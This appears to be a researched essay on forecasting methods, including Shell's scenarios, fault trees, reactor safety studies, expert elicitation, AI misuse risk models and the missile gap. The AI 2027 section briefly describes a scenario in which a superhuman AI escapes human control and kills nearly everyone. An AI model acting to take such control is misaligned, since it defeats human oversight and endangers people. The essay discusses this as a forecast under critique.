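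The planners concluded that the market would tighten and prices would rise. They did not know when this would happen, how far prices would rise or how governments would respond. In September 1972 they presented six scenarios to top management.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted around 1975, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted around 1975, and governments step in |
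| A3 | Supply is disrupted around 1975, and nobody finds a solution |
| B1 | Oil is sufficient because economies grow slowly for about ten years |
| B2 | Oil is sufficient because producers cooperate and consumers quickly cut their use |
| B3 | Oil is sufficient because of three "miracles" |

The planners wrote the B scenarios, which they did not believe, to show managers how much had to go right for business to continue as usual. One of the miracles in B3 was that explorers would find enough oil in every major region. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. If there were four regions and their chances were independent, all four would succeed less than 1% of the time. B3 also required that producers pump as much as consumers wanted and that no war or accident interrupt supply once the spare capacity was gone.

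The presentation impressed top managers, but Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" acted on it. For 1973 the planners dropped the B scenarios and treated the disruption as certain. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to show managers how much they would regret preparing too early. They also warned that Shell would lose most of its drilling concessions and that oil would become a slow-growing business. That October, Arab producers began an embargo, and oil prices soon quadrupled.

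### Did the scenarios give Shell an advantage?

Mind Tools, a management training website, repeats a popular claim that Shell rose from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second in a year. Even if the ranking is right, it is weak evidence that scenario planning helped, because the price rise brought large profits to the whole industry and one company's position after one event can have many causes.

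Wack's own account makes it unlikely that the scenarios gave Shell a large early benefit. A new oil facility took about five years to bring into service, so Shell must have decided on most of the refineries it had in 1974 before it saw the 1973 scenarios. Wack also writes that the embargo itself persuaded the remaining doubters. If the scenarios helped, they probably did so by letting managers react faster once the crisis had begun. Wack says Shell was able to adjust faster because it gave its national companies more freedom. According to an introduction to his article, Shell also sold surplus oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling.

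Other decisions turned out worse. Newland's study had encouraged Shell to diversify into coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell agreed to buy half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business, which soon lost its orders and a great deal of money.

Shell was not the only company to foresee that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would restrict supply. Jenny Andersson notes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that BP also predicted this in a 1967 study. A fair test of scenarios would compare Shell's decisions with those of a company that had the same warning but used ordinary forecasts. BP might be a good first comparison.

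Most of the evidence for Shell's success with scenarios comes from people connected with the company. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with establishing its reputation for scenario planning. Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte wrote *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), and two of the three worked for Shell. Shell also paid the historians who wrote its corporate history.

Fosbrook found that even accounts that seemed independent had a common source. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote *The Age of Heretics*, which presented Wack as a visionary, and ghost-wrote two books for former Shell planners, *The Art of the Long View* and *The Living Company*. Shell planners and executives who described the scenarios in 1979 and 1980 had not mentioned Wack.

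Fosbrook concludes that the link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits is questionable. Turnbull replies, drawing on Wack's papers, that the scenarios did influence the company, for example by leading Shell's leaders to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. This is good evidence that the scenarios changed some of what Shell did, but it doesn't show that they made the company more successful.

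The warnings also served Shell's interests. Turnbull argues that Shell promoted energy saving partly to discourage producing countries from nationalising more oil and consuming countries from interfering in its business. Andersson describes how Shell borrowed two scenarios from Kahn's institute. In one, free trade and multinational companies brought prosperity, while in the other, government control brought decline. Neither showed government control succeeding, so a minister who saw only these two would have had reason to ask for another.

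Shell's planners had no official secrets to protect, but they marked at least some of their scenarios "Restricted", and outsiders could not check the originals against the legend that Shell had anticipated the oil shock until much later. Harvard Business Review (2013) defends the scenarios differently, arguing that they were never really about predicting the future. That may be true, but then anticipating the oil shock is not evidence that they worked.

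Researchers can still test whether scenarios change how people think. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management researcher Paul Schoemaker found that writing scenarios could lead people to widen their estimates of what might happen. He suggested that people's tendency to find detailed stories more plausible can help correct their overconfidence. This supports a modest version of Shell's case for scenarios, though people with wider estimates do not necessarily make better investments.

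### *AI 2027*

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* online with its supporting forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. In October a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In one, they race on, AI far beyond human ability arrives around the end of the year, and it later kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control of the AI.

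The authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on role-played exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The dates came partly from separate models. One used measurements by the testing organisation METR of the longest software tasks that AI could complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. That length had been doubling every few months. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take:

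T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never reaches 10T, however large n is. If T is 4.5 months, AI can handle tasks of any length within 45 months.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model. One complaint was that the starting point hardly affected the forecast. With T at 4.5 months, ten doublings take about 29 months. If AI starts with tasks a thousand times shorter, it needs twenty doublings, but these take only about 40 months. Lifland replied that later doublings could be expected to get easier, since someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify a figure of 10% rather than 2%. Lifland also accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

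Other critics doubted the sequence of events more than the calculations. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it very unlikely that so many steps would happen on schedule. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions would take decades to adopt even very capable AI. The title of *AI 2027* also misled some readers. The forecasters later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

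The authors have since moved those dates both later and earlier. In their new model, published in December 2025, fully automated coding arrives several years later than in the old one. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029, but by April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028.

In February 2026 they also checked their own forecast, and estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted on quantitative measures. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, and the best systems reached about 75% that summer. At 65% of the forecast pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028.

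Some of AI 2027's forecasts for 2026 are too vague to grade. It predicted that the job market for junior software engineers would be "in turmoil" late in the year, which is about as hard to score as the prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts in RAND's Delphi study. AI 2027 was broadly right that AI would be writing much of the leading companies' code by then. But in December 2026, three months before the superhuman coder was due, AI agents still failed at many research tasks, and Kokotajlo's revised date looked more plausible than the original.

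## Fault trees and expert probabilities: from missiles to nuclear power plants

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, whereas a scenario like *AI 2027* follows one chain of events forwards. Analysts use the tree to calculate the disaster's probability. According to Ericson (1999), H. A. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed the technique around 1961 to study the launch controls of the Air Force's new Minuteman missile. The Air Force wanted to know how likely a missile was to launch without an order. There were no past cases to count, but engineers knew how often many of the electronic parts failed.

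### Gates and probabilities

Bell Laboratories finished its study in September 1962, and Boeing then coordinated fault trees from seven Minuteman contractors, including itself. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written around 1963, reprints parts of the study, including an example about a household hot-water tank. The tank bursts if the gas burner doesn't turn off and the relief valve fails to release the pressure. The burner stays on if the temperature sensor fails, the controller fails or the gas valve sticks open.

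In the diagram, an AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. If the events are independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely, the formulas are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When both probabilities are small, the last term hardly matters and analysts can add the two probabilities. Suppose each of the tank's four parts has a one in 1,000 chance of being broken. The probability that the burner stays on is then about 0.003, and the probability that the tank bursts is 0.003 × 0.001, or three in a million.

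The probabilities at the bottom of the tree come from failure rates. In Bell's example, a circuit that fails 250 times per billion hours has a 0.0075 chance of failing within 30,000 hours. Engineers could use the same mathematics to calculate how much inspections reduce the risk. If an accident requires two parts to be broken at once, repairing one of them as soon as it fails roughly halves the chance of the accident. A single check halfway through the period cuts the chance by a quarter. The reduction is the same whether engineers check the more reliable part or the less reliable one.

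### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of failures that are not independent can give a badly wrong answer. Boeing's plan included a proof that if the same event appears in two branches that meet at an AND gate, multiplying the branches always gives too low an answer. Suppose one safeguard fails if A or B happens, the other fails if A and C both happen, and each event has a probability of 0.001. Multiplying the two branches gives about two in a billion. But A alone makes the first safeguard fail, so both safeguards fail whenever A and C happen, and the true probability is one in a million, 500 times higher.

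Analysts can correct this error with algebra, but only if somebody has drawn the shared event on the tree. Suppose a plant has three backup pumps, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail one time in a billion. If 1% of pump failures come from something that stops all three, such as a bad batch of seals, they all fail about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Adding a fourth pump with the same seals would hardly reduce that risk.

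In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor.

The Minuteman analysts had left out many causes of this sort. Their ground rules assumed a system "properly connected and properly operated", and their definition of a fault excluded human intervention. These exclusions were reasonable for finding weak circuits, but they meant that the final number covered only part of the chance of an accidental launch. Bell Laboratories warned that people tend to trust such numbers while "forgetting their shaky foundations". No Minuteman has launched by accident, but sixty years without an accidental launch would be likely whether the yearly chance was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

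The method became public quickly. Engineers discussed it at a 1965 symposium on system safety that Boeing and the University of Washington held in Seattle, and Boeing later used it in designing aircraft. Publishing the method revealed no secrets, although a detailed tree of the launch controls might have helped a saboteur.

### The accident study that stayed in a drawer

The Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, both promoted the nuclear power industry and regulated it. In 1957 the commission published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident it considered credible at a large reactor. The study estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Its probabilities for such an accident were only opinions, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

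By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, so the commission had scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory update the figures. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. It assumed the worst possible weather, a reactor with no containment building (the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material), and the escape of half the core into the air. But nobody could convincingly estimate how unlikely such an accident was.

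J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the agency that later took over regulation, describes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) how officials feared the public's reaction to an update of the 1957 damage estimate, which they never published. In 1965 the commission told Congress's atomic energy committee that damage could exceed the 1957 estimate, but it gave no figures. The commission could keep the results from the public without classifying them, by leaving the work unfinished.

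The commission released the papers in 1973, after lawyers for an environmental group threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. They included a remark that a disaster might affect an area the size of Pennsylvania. If the commission had published the study in 1965, it could have explained the assumptions itself. Now critics could argue that it had hidden results it didn't like, and no new calculation could answer that charge. This damage is hard to separate from that caused by a public fight over emergency cooling systems, which was already under way. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975.

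### The Reactor Safety Study

The old commission had already started a study meant to supply the missing probabilities. In 1972 it chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a team of about 60 people. Their Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in October 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

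An event tree runs forwards from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails in one in ten of those cases. So the core melts once in 100,000 years, and a large amount of radioactive material escapes once in a million. The team then combined the releases with weather and population data to estimate deaths.

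Rasmussen's team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 reactors. They estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one melt every 200 years across all 100. They expected most melts to kill few people or none.

The executive summary put an average American's yearly chance of dying at one in 4,000 for motor vehicle accidents, one in 2 million for lightning and one in 5 billion for reactor accidents. The comparison was misleading, because the reactor figure counted only people who died soon after an accident. In the worst accident the team considered, about 3,300 people would die soon afterwards, and cancer would kill some 45,000 over the following decades. The reactor figure was also a model's estimate, while the figures for cars and lightning came from recorded deaths.

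The team handled shared causes fairly arbitrarily. When they suspected that two failures were linked but had no data, they often took the geometric mean of two extremes. For two pumps that each fail one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is one in a million if they are independent and one in 1,000 if they always fail together. The geometric mean is about one in 30,000, regardless of how closely the two pumps' failures are actually linked.

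Outsiders could at least find such problems, because the study was public. A group from the American Physical Society criticised the draft for underestimating later cancer deaths, and the final version gave higher figures.

### The Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

After members of Congress repeatedly asked about the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its September 1978 report, the group praised fault trees and event trees and urged the regulator to use them more. Rasmussen's team had said their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five either way. Lewis's group thought this uncertainty was "greatly understated" and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It criticized the study's thin data, weak treatment of failures with shared causes, and doubtful statistics. It also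 found the calculations hard to follow and the executive summary a poor description of the report.

In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. On 28 March a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, little radiation escaped, and most scientists think the effects on health were very small.

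The accident supported part of Rasmussen's work. Regulators had worried most about a very large pipe suddenly breaking, while the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The small radioactive release also fitted the study's claim that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant.

The accident counts against Rasmussen's figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, though a single accident is weak evidence. American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so his rate implied about a 2% chance of a core melt, while a rate of one in 2,000 would have implied about 18%. The accident was therefore roughly nine times as likely under the higher rate.

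The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Excluding smaller accidents at some early reactors, five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, at the edge of Rasmussen's range. The comparison is imperfect because these reactors differed from the two he studied. The three Fukushima meltdowns also shared a cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup power equipment.

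### Asking experts in NUREG-1150

Some numbers in a reactor study cannot come from failure records. For example, nobody had tested a full-size containment building with a molten core to find out when it would burst. In December 1990 the regulator published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants, which used expert elicitation to estimate such numbers. Reviewers of a 1987 draft had complained that its use of experts was too informal, so the organisers designed a stricter procedure. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt described it in *Eliciting Probabilities from Experts in Complex Technical Problems* (1991).

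The organisers first picked the questions that most affected the results and had the least data. They recruited experts from laboratories, universities and companies to get a range of views. Specialists in probability then trained the experts, warned them about common biases and had them practise.

The experts could split a hard question into easier ones. To estimate how likely a containment building was to fail, for example, an expert might consider how much molten material would escape from the reactor vessel, how far it would raise the pressure and how much pressure the building could withstand. The experts had time to run calculations, and then, unlike in a Delphi study, they met face to face to present their evidence and argue about it. Afterwards each gave their own probabilities in a private interview, and the interviewers recorded the reasons.

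The analysts averaged the experts' probability distributions, giving each expert equal weight. This keeps disagreement visible, but other rules are also defensible. If one expert estimates a probability of one in 1,000 and another estimates one in 100,000, the ordinary average is about one in 2,000, which is about five times the geometric mean of one in 10,000.

For Surry, NUREG-1150 put the average chance of core damage from failures inside the plant at about one in 25,000 a year. That is close to Rasmussen's figure, but the agreement is only modest reassurance because the two models rely on similar methods. Recording the reasons for the judgments was probably a more useful improvement, because later readers could see which were based on experiments and which were guesses.

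### Overconfidence and tested experts

The training was necessary because people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported a well-known test of this in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982). Students answered factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the true values. About 20 true values in 1,000 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Practice with feedback helped, but the ranges were still much too narrow.

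Experts can do just as badly. In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven prominent engineers how much more earth a test embankment could carry before it collapsed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true answer, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this result would have had a less than 1% chance of happening.

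Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, proposed a remedy in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts ask each expert test questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. They give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges contain nine answers out of ten counts for more than one whose ranges contain three.

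Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights using some of the test questions from 33 studies and checked them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration with informativeness. Its ranges were much more informative but somewhat less well calibrated, so a regulator who worries more about surprises than about vague ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights. The test questions also have to resemble the real ones, which is easier to arrange for pump failures than for a molten core.

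### Calculating the risk of AI misuse

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposed asking experts what an AI model's test scores imply about real harm, and cited the nuclear regulator's use of elicitation as a precedent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

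expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI increases each of the four by 50%, expected damage becomes about five times as large. Errors multiply in the same way.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. For one model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, experts estimated how each number would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each was asked for about 50 estimates per round over two rounds, with a discussion in between.

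This was too much work to repeat for every model, so for the other eight they had an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. They estimated that the AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine cases. In the other two it seemed to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the no-AI baseline, which lowered the averages. The models also leave out any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI has also improved a great deal since October 2025.

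For the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high in the humans' estimate as in the simulated experts'. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared other AI models with human experts and found that Claude Opus 4.1 gave systematically higher risks than one of the human panels, though it ranked the tasks in the same order. The direction of the error may therefore depend on which AI model simulates the experts.

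Simulated experts may also share a cause of error, since five characters played by one AI model all depend on the same training. Using different AI models may not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of AI models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the answers of 1,321 human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely. They may be getting better at the question, or their training may be getting more alike, but we can't tell which from the spread of their answers.

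The steps of an attack raise the same problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models assume the steps are independent and rarely justify this assumption, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success if the steps are independent, but a 50% chance if the same skill decides all five. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has, but experts may struggle to keep that condition in mind through dozens of estimates.

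### A check against a laboratory trial

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. Leading AI models have since outscored expert virologists on such a test.

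A good test score may not translate into laboratory skill. In a 2025 trial, the non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to making a virus. About five of those with internet access alone (6.6%) completed all three, compared with about four of those who also had AI models (5.2%). The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may help more.

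In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report asking 77 people beforehand to predict the result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, came closest with a median of 16%, while the virologists predicted 40%. This fits Cooke's view that tested performance is a better guide than reputation, but the groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant.

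Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the larger question either. The 15 most accurate respondents put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a larger panel of 272 experts about catastrophic harm from AI up to 2030, but the shared biases in Dalkey's Delphi experiments are a reason not to rely on the size of a panel alone.

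*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI risk modelling as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical fields. Nuclear analysts could check the lower parts of their fault trees against records from thousands of pumps and valves. Jackson and colleagues note that AI modellers have few such records, and that the catastrophes they want to predict have not happened. They suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the possible safeguards in the same order, even if their damage estimates differ. They also warn that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because they leave out some of the ways AI could cause harm. A company could use such a model to choose between two safeguards, but not to show that its total risk is below a legal limit.

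## The missile gap and Team B: secret estimates of Soviet strength

Intelligence analysts, like nuclear engineers and AI modellers, often have to estimate things they cannot observe, but historians can sometimes find out later how far off the estimates were. Between 1957 and 1961, American agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". In 1976 the CIA gave its secret data to panels of outsiders, known as Team B, and asked them for a rival estimate.

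### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American officers counted 28 new Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts guessed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. To forecast production, they started from the Bison factory's floor space, assumed its workers would speed up with practice, and added a second factory that did not yet exist. By 1956 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within about five years.

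Economists at the CIA then noticed a pattern in the bombers' tail numbers. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was probably building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the Air Force essentially kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles). In November the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The match might be a coincidence, but at the time of the forecast nobody had seen a missile on a launcher outside the test range.

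The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint and usually secret judgments. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote. From 1960 the estimates counted launchers rather than missiles, because a missile in a warehouse is not an immediate threat. The table compares four estimates of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have, or had, in 1961.

| Estimate issued | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
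|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | No separate figure |

Later analysis put the true number in mid-1961 at four. The CIA's forecast from the previous summer was almost 40 times that number, and even the Army and Navy's was more than 12 times as high.

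The Air Force's estimate for 1961 was not much less accurate than the CIA's. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) shows that the Air Force disagreed mainly about later years. For mid-1963, the Air Force predicted 640 launchers and the majority predicted 350 to 450, but the Soviet Union had 91.

### Counting missiles nobody had seen

American radar and other sensors tracked Soviet test flights, so analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself, but they had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was deploying them. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 calling this evidence "fragmentary and equivocal". According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the missile too important to leave them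 out.

One way to estimate the number of Soviet missiles was to calculate what a factory could produce. In an annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), analysts assumed that a single large factory, which they had not managed to find, had started production in early 1959 and reached 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960. If output rose steadily over those 18 months, the factory would have made 90 to 135 missiles, and another 120 to 180 in the following year. The total of 210 to 315 is close to the analysts' own total of 200 to 300.

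Analysts also worked backwards from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. In February 1960 they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers would give the Soviet Union a very good chance of crippling American bomber bases in 1961. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, so they forecast a smaller force that would still be a "substantial" threat. The Air Force credited the Soviet missile with better accuracy and reliability, so it thought fewer would be enough at first. But it believed Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and forecast that they would have 880 launchers by mid-1964.

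By August the agencies had admitted, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that such calculations depended too heavily on their assumptions to be a reliable guide. They still had to choose among three illustrative programmes, which would reach 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963.

The analysts' most important mistake was expecting the Soviet Union to deploy its first intercontinental missile widely. They expected this because the missile flew well and also launched satellites. But it was enormous, depended on railways and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

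The same estimators did much better on medium-range missiles, which the Soviet Union really was deploying in large numbers. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961, and photographs later supported a figure of 250 to 300. British analysts were more accurate than the Americans on intercontinental missiles but did relatively poorly on medium-range ones. The two groups had very similar raw intelligence, which suggests that their assumptions mattered a great deal.

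### When is finding nothing evidence?

In August 1960, the head of Army intelligence objected that his colleagues were ignoring negative evidence. They had searched for launch sites and found none, and he thought that dismissing this evidence as insufficient made their estimates unrealistically high. The Air Force replied that the searchers had not looked in enough places.

Either side could have been right, depending on how much of the country the searchers had covered. In June 1961, the CIA thought its estimate of 50 to 100 launchers implied 10 to 15 sites. Suppose there were 12, scattered at random across the areas where missiles could go. If cameras had covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing all 12 sites would be 28%. If they had covered half, it would be about one in 4,000. The U-2 spy plane had not photographed most of the likely areas, so the Army's argument was sound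 but fairly weak in 1960.

Some officers claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles, which no photograph could have refuted. General George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Strategic Air Command, gave briefings arguing that the missiles were in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

### Who gained, and who could object

A large Soviet missile force was a good argument for a large American one, so the Air Force gained from high estimates. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gained from low ones. Kaplan writes that this was one reason few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, although they were the closest to the truth. Self-interest can't fully explain the overestimates, since the CIA had no missiles to buy and its estimates were also far too high.

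Many experts also reviewed the estimates. The CIA consulted about 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, as well as a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In August 1959 the Hyland panel noted that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 test flights since the panel last met, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected then. It correctly concluded that the Soviet Union was not rushing the programme, but still thought the country might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. The panel included people who ran American missile programmes, who could judge the engineering very well but could not tell from it what Soviet leaders had decided.

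RAND's analysts were in a worse position, because after 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors. RAND then got its figures from the Air Force and, according to Kaplan, hardly anyone at RAND knew that other agencies disagreed. The analysts did test their conclusions against different assumptions, as they had in the bomber base study. They had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles and thought it more than reasonable to try 150 or 250, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

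Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, heard from Air Force contacts that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. He told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, and in August 1958 the two men confronted Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles said the Soviets had run only six tests of intercontinental missiles. Lanphier replied that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so either the count or the official forecast was wrong. This was a good argument, but he and Symington doubted the count, when the error was actually in the forecast.

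### The Gaither report and the 1960 election

The Gaither report had already made the public more anxious. It began as a study of fallout shelters that the government commissioned in spring 1957. The chairman, Rowan Gaither, also chaired RAND's board. Robert Sprague, who worked on the study, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986) that someone from another committee briefed Gaither and RAND's other trustees and urged a wider scope. Sprague and the others agreed because they thought an enemy would probably not attack if the bomber force was well protected. More than 90 people took part. The panel delivered its top secret report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), on 7 November, and warned that the population and the bombers were badly exposed.

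On 20 December the *Washington Post* published an alarming account of the report. Vice President Richard Nixon told colleagues that the press version was far worse than the report and saw little harm in releasing the recommendations. Others refused to publish even a summary. The government agreed to declassify the report only in January 1973, after an appeal by *The New York Times*.

The panel mostly repeated the intelligence agencies' estimates. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, compared its report with his own testimony to senators and found that, with some exceptions, it added nothing significant about Soviet capabilities. Readers of the leaks, however, might reasonably have thought that a large independent panel had confirmed the agencies' fears.

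Public debate also compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build, as Greg Thielmann points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new estimate was the first of what the Soviet Union probably would do. He was right to make the change, but it looked like a convenient way to make the gap disappear.

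President Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the gap, including the U-2 photographs and the earlier mistake about bombers, but he could not explain these reasons to Symington without revealing secret sources. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy warned of Soviet superiority in missiles throughout his campaign and won the election in November 1960. Throughout these years, the United States had at least as many intercontinental missiles deployed as the Soviet Union.

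### Satellites close the gap

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over its territory ended. That August CORONA, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights had, but in less detail. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev's missile force hardly existed.

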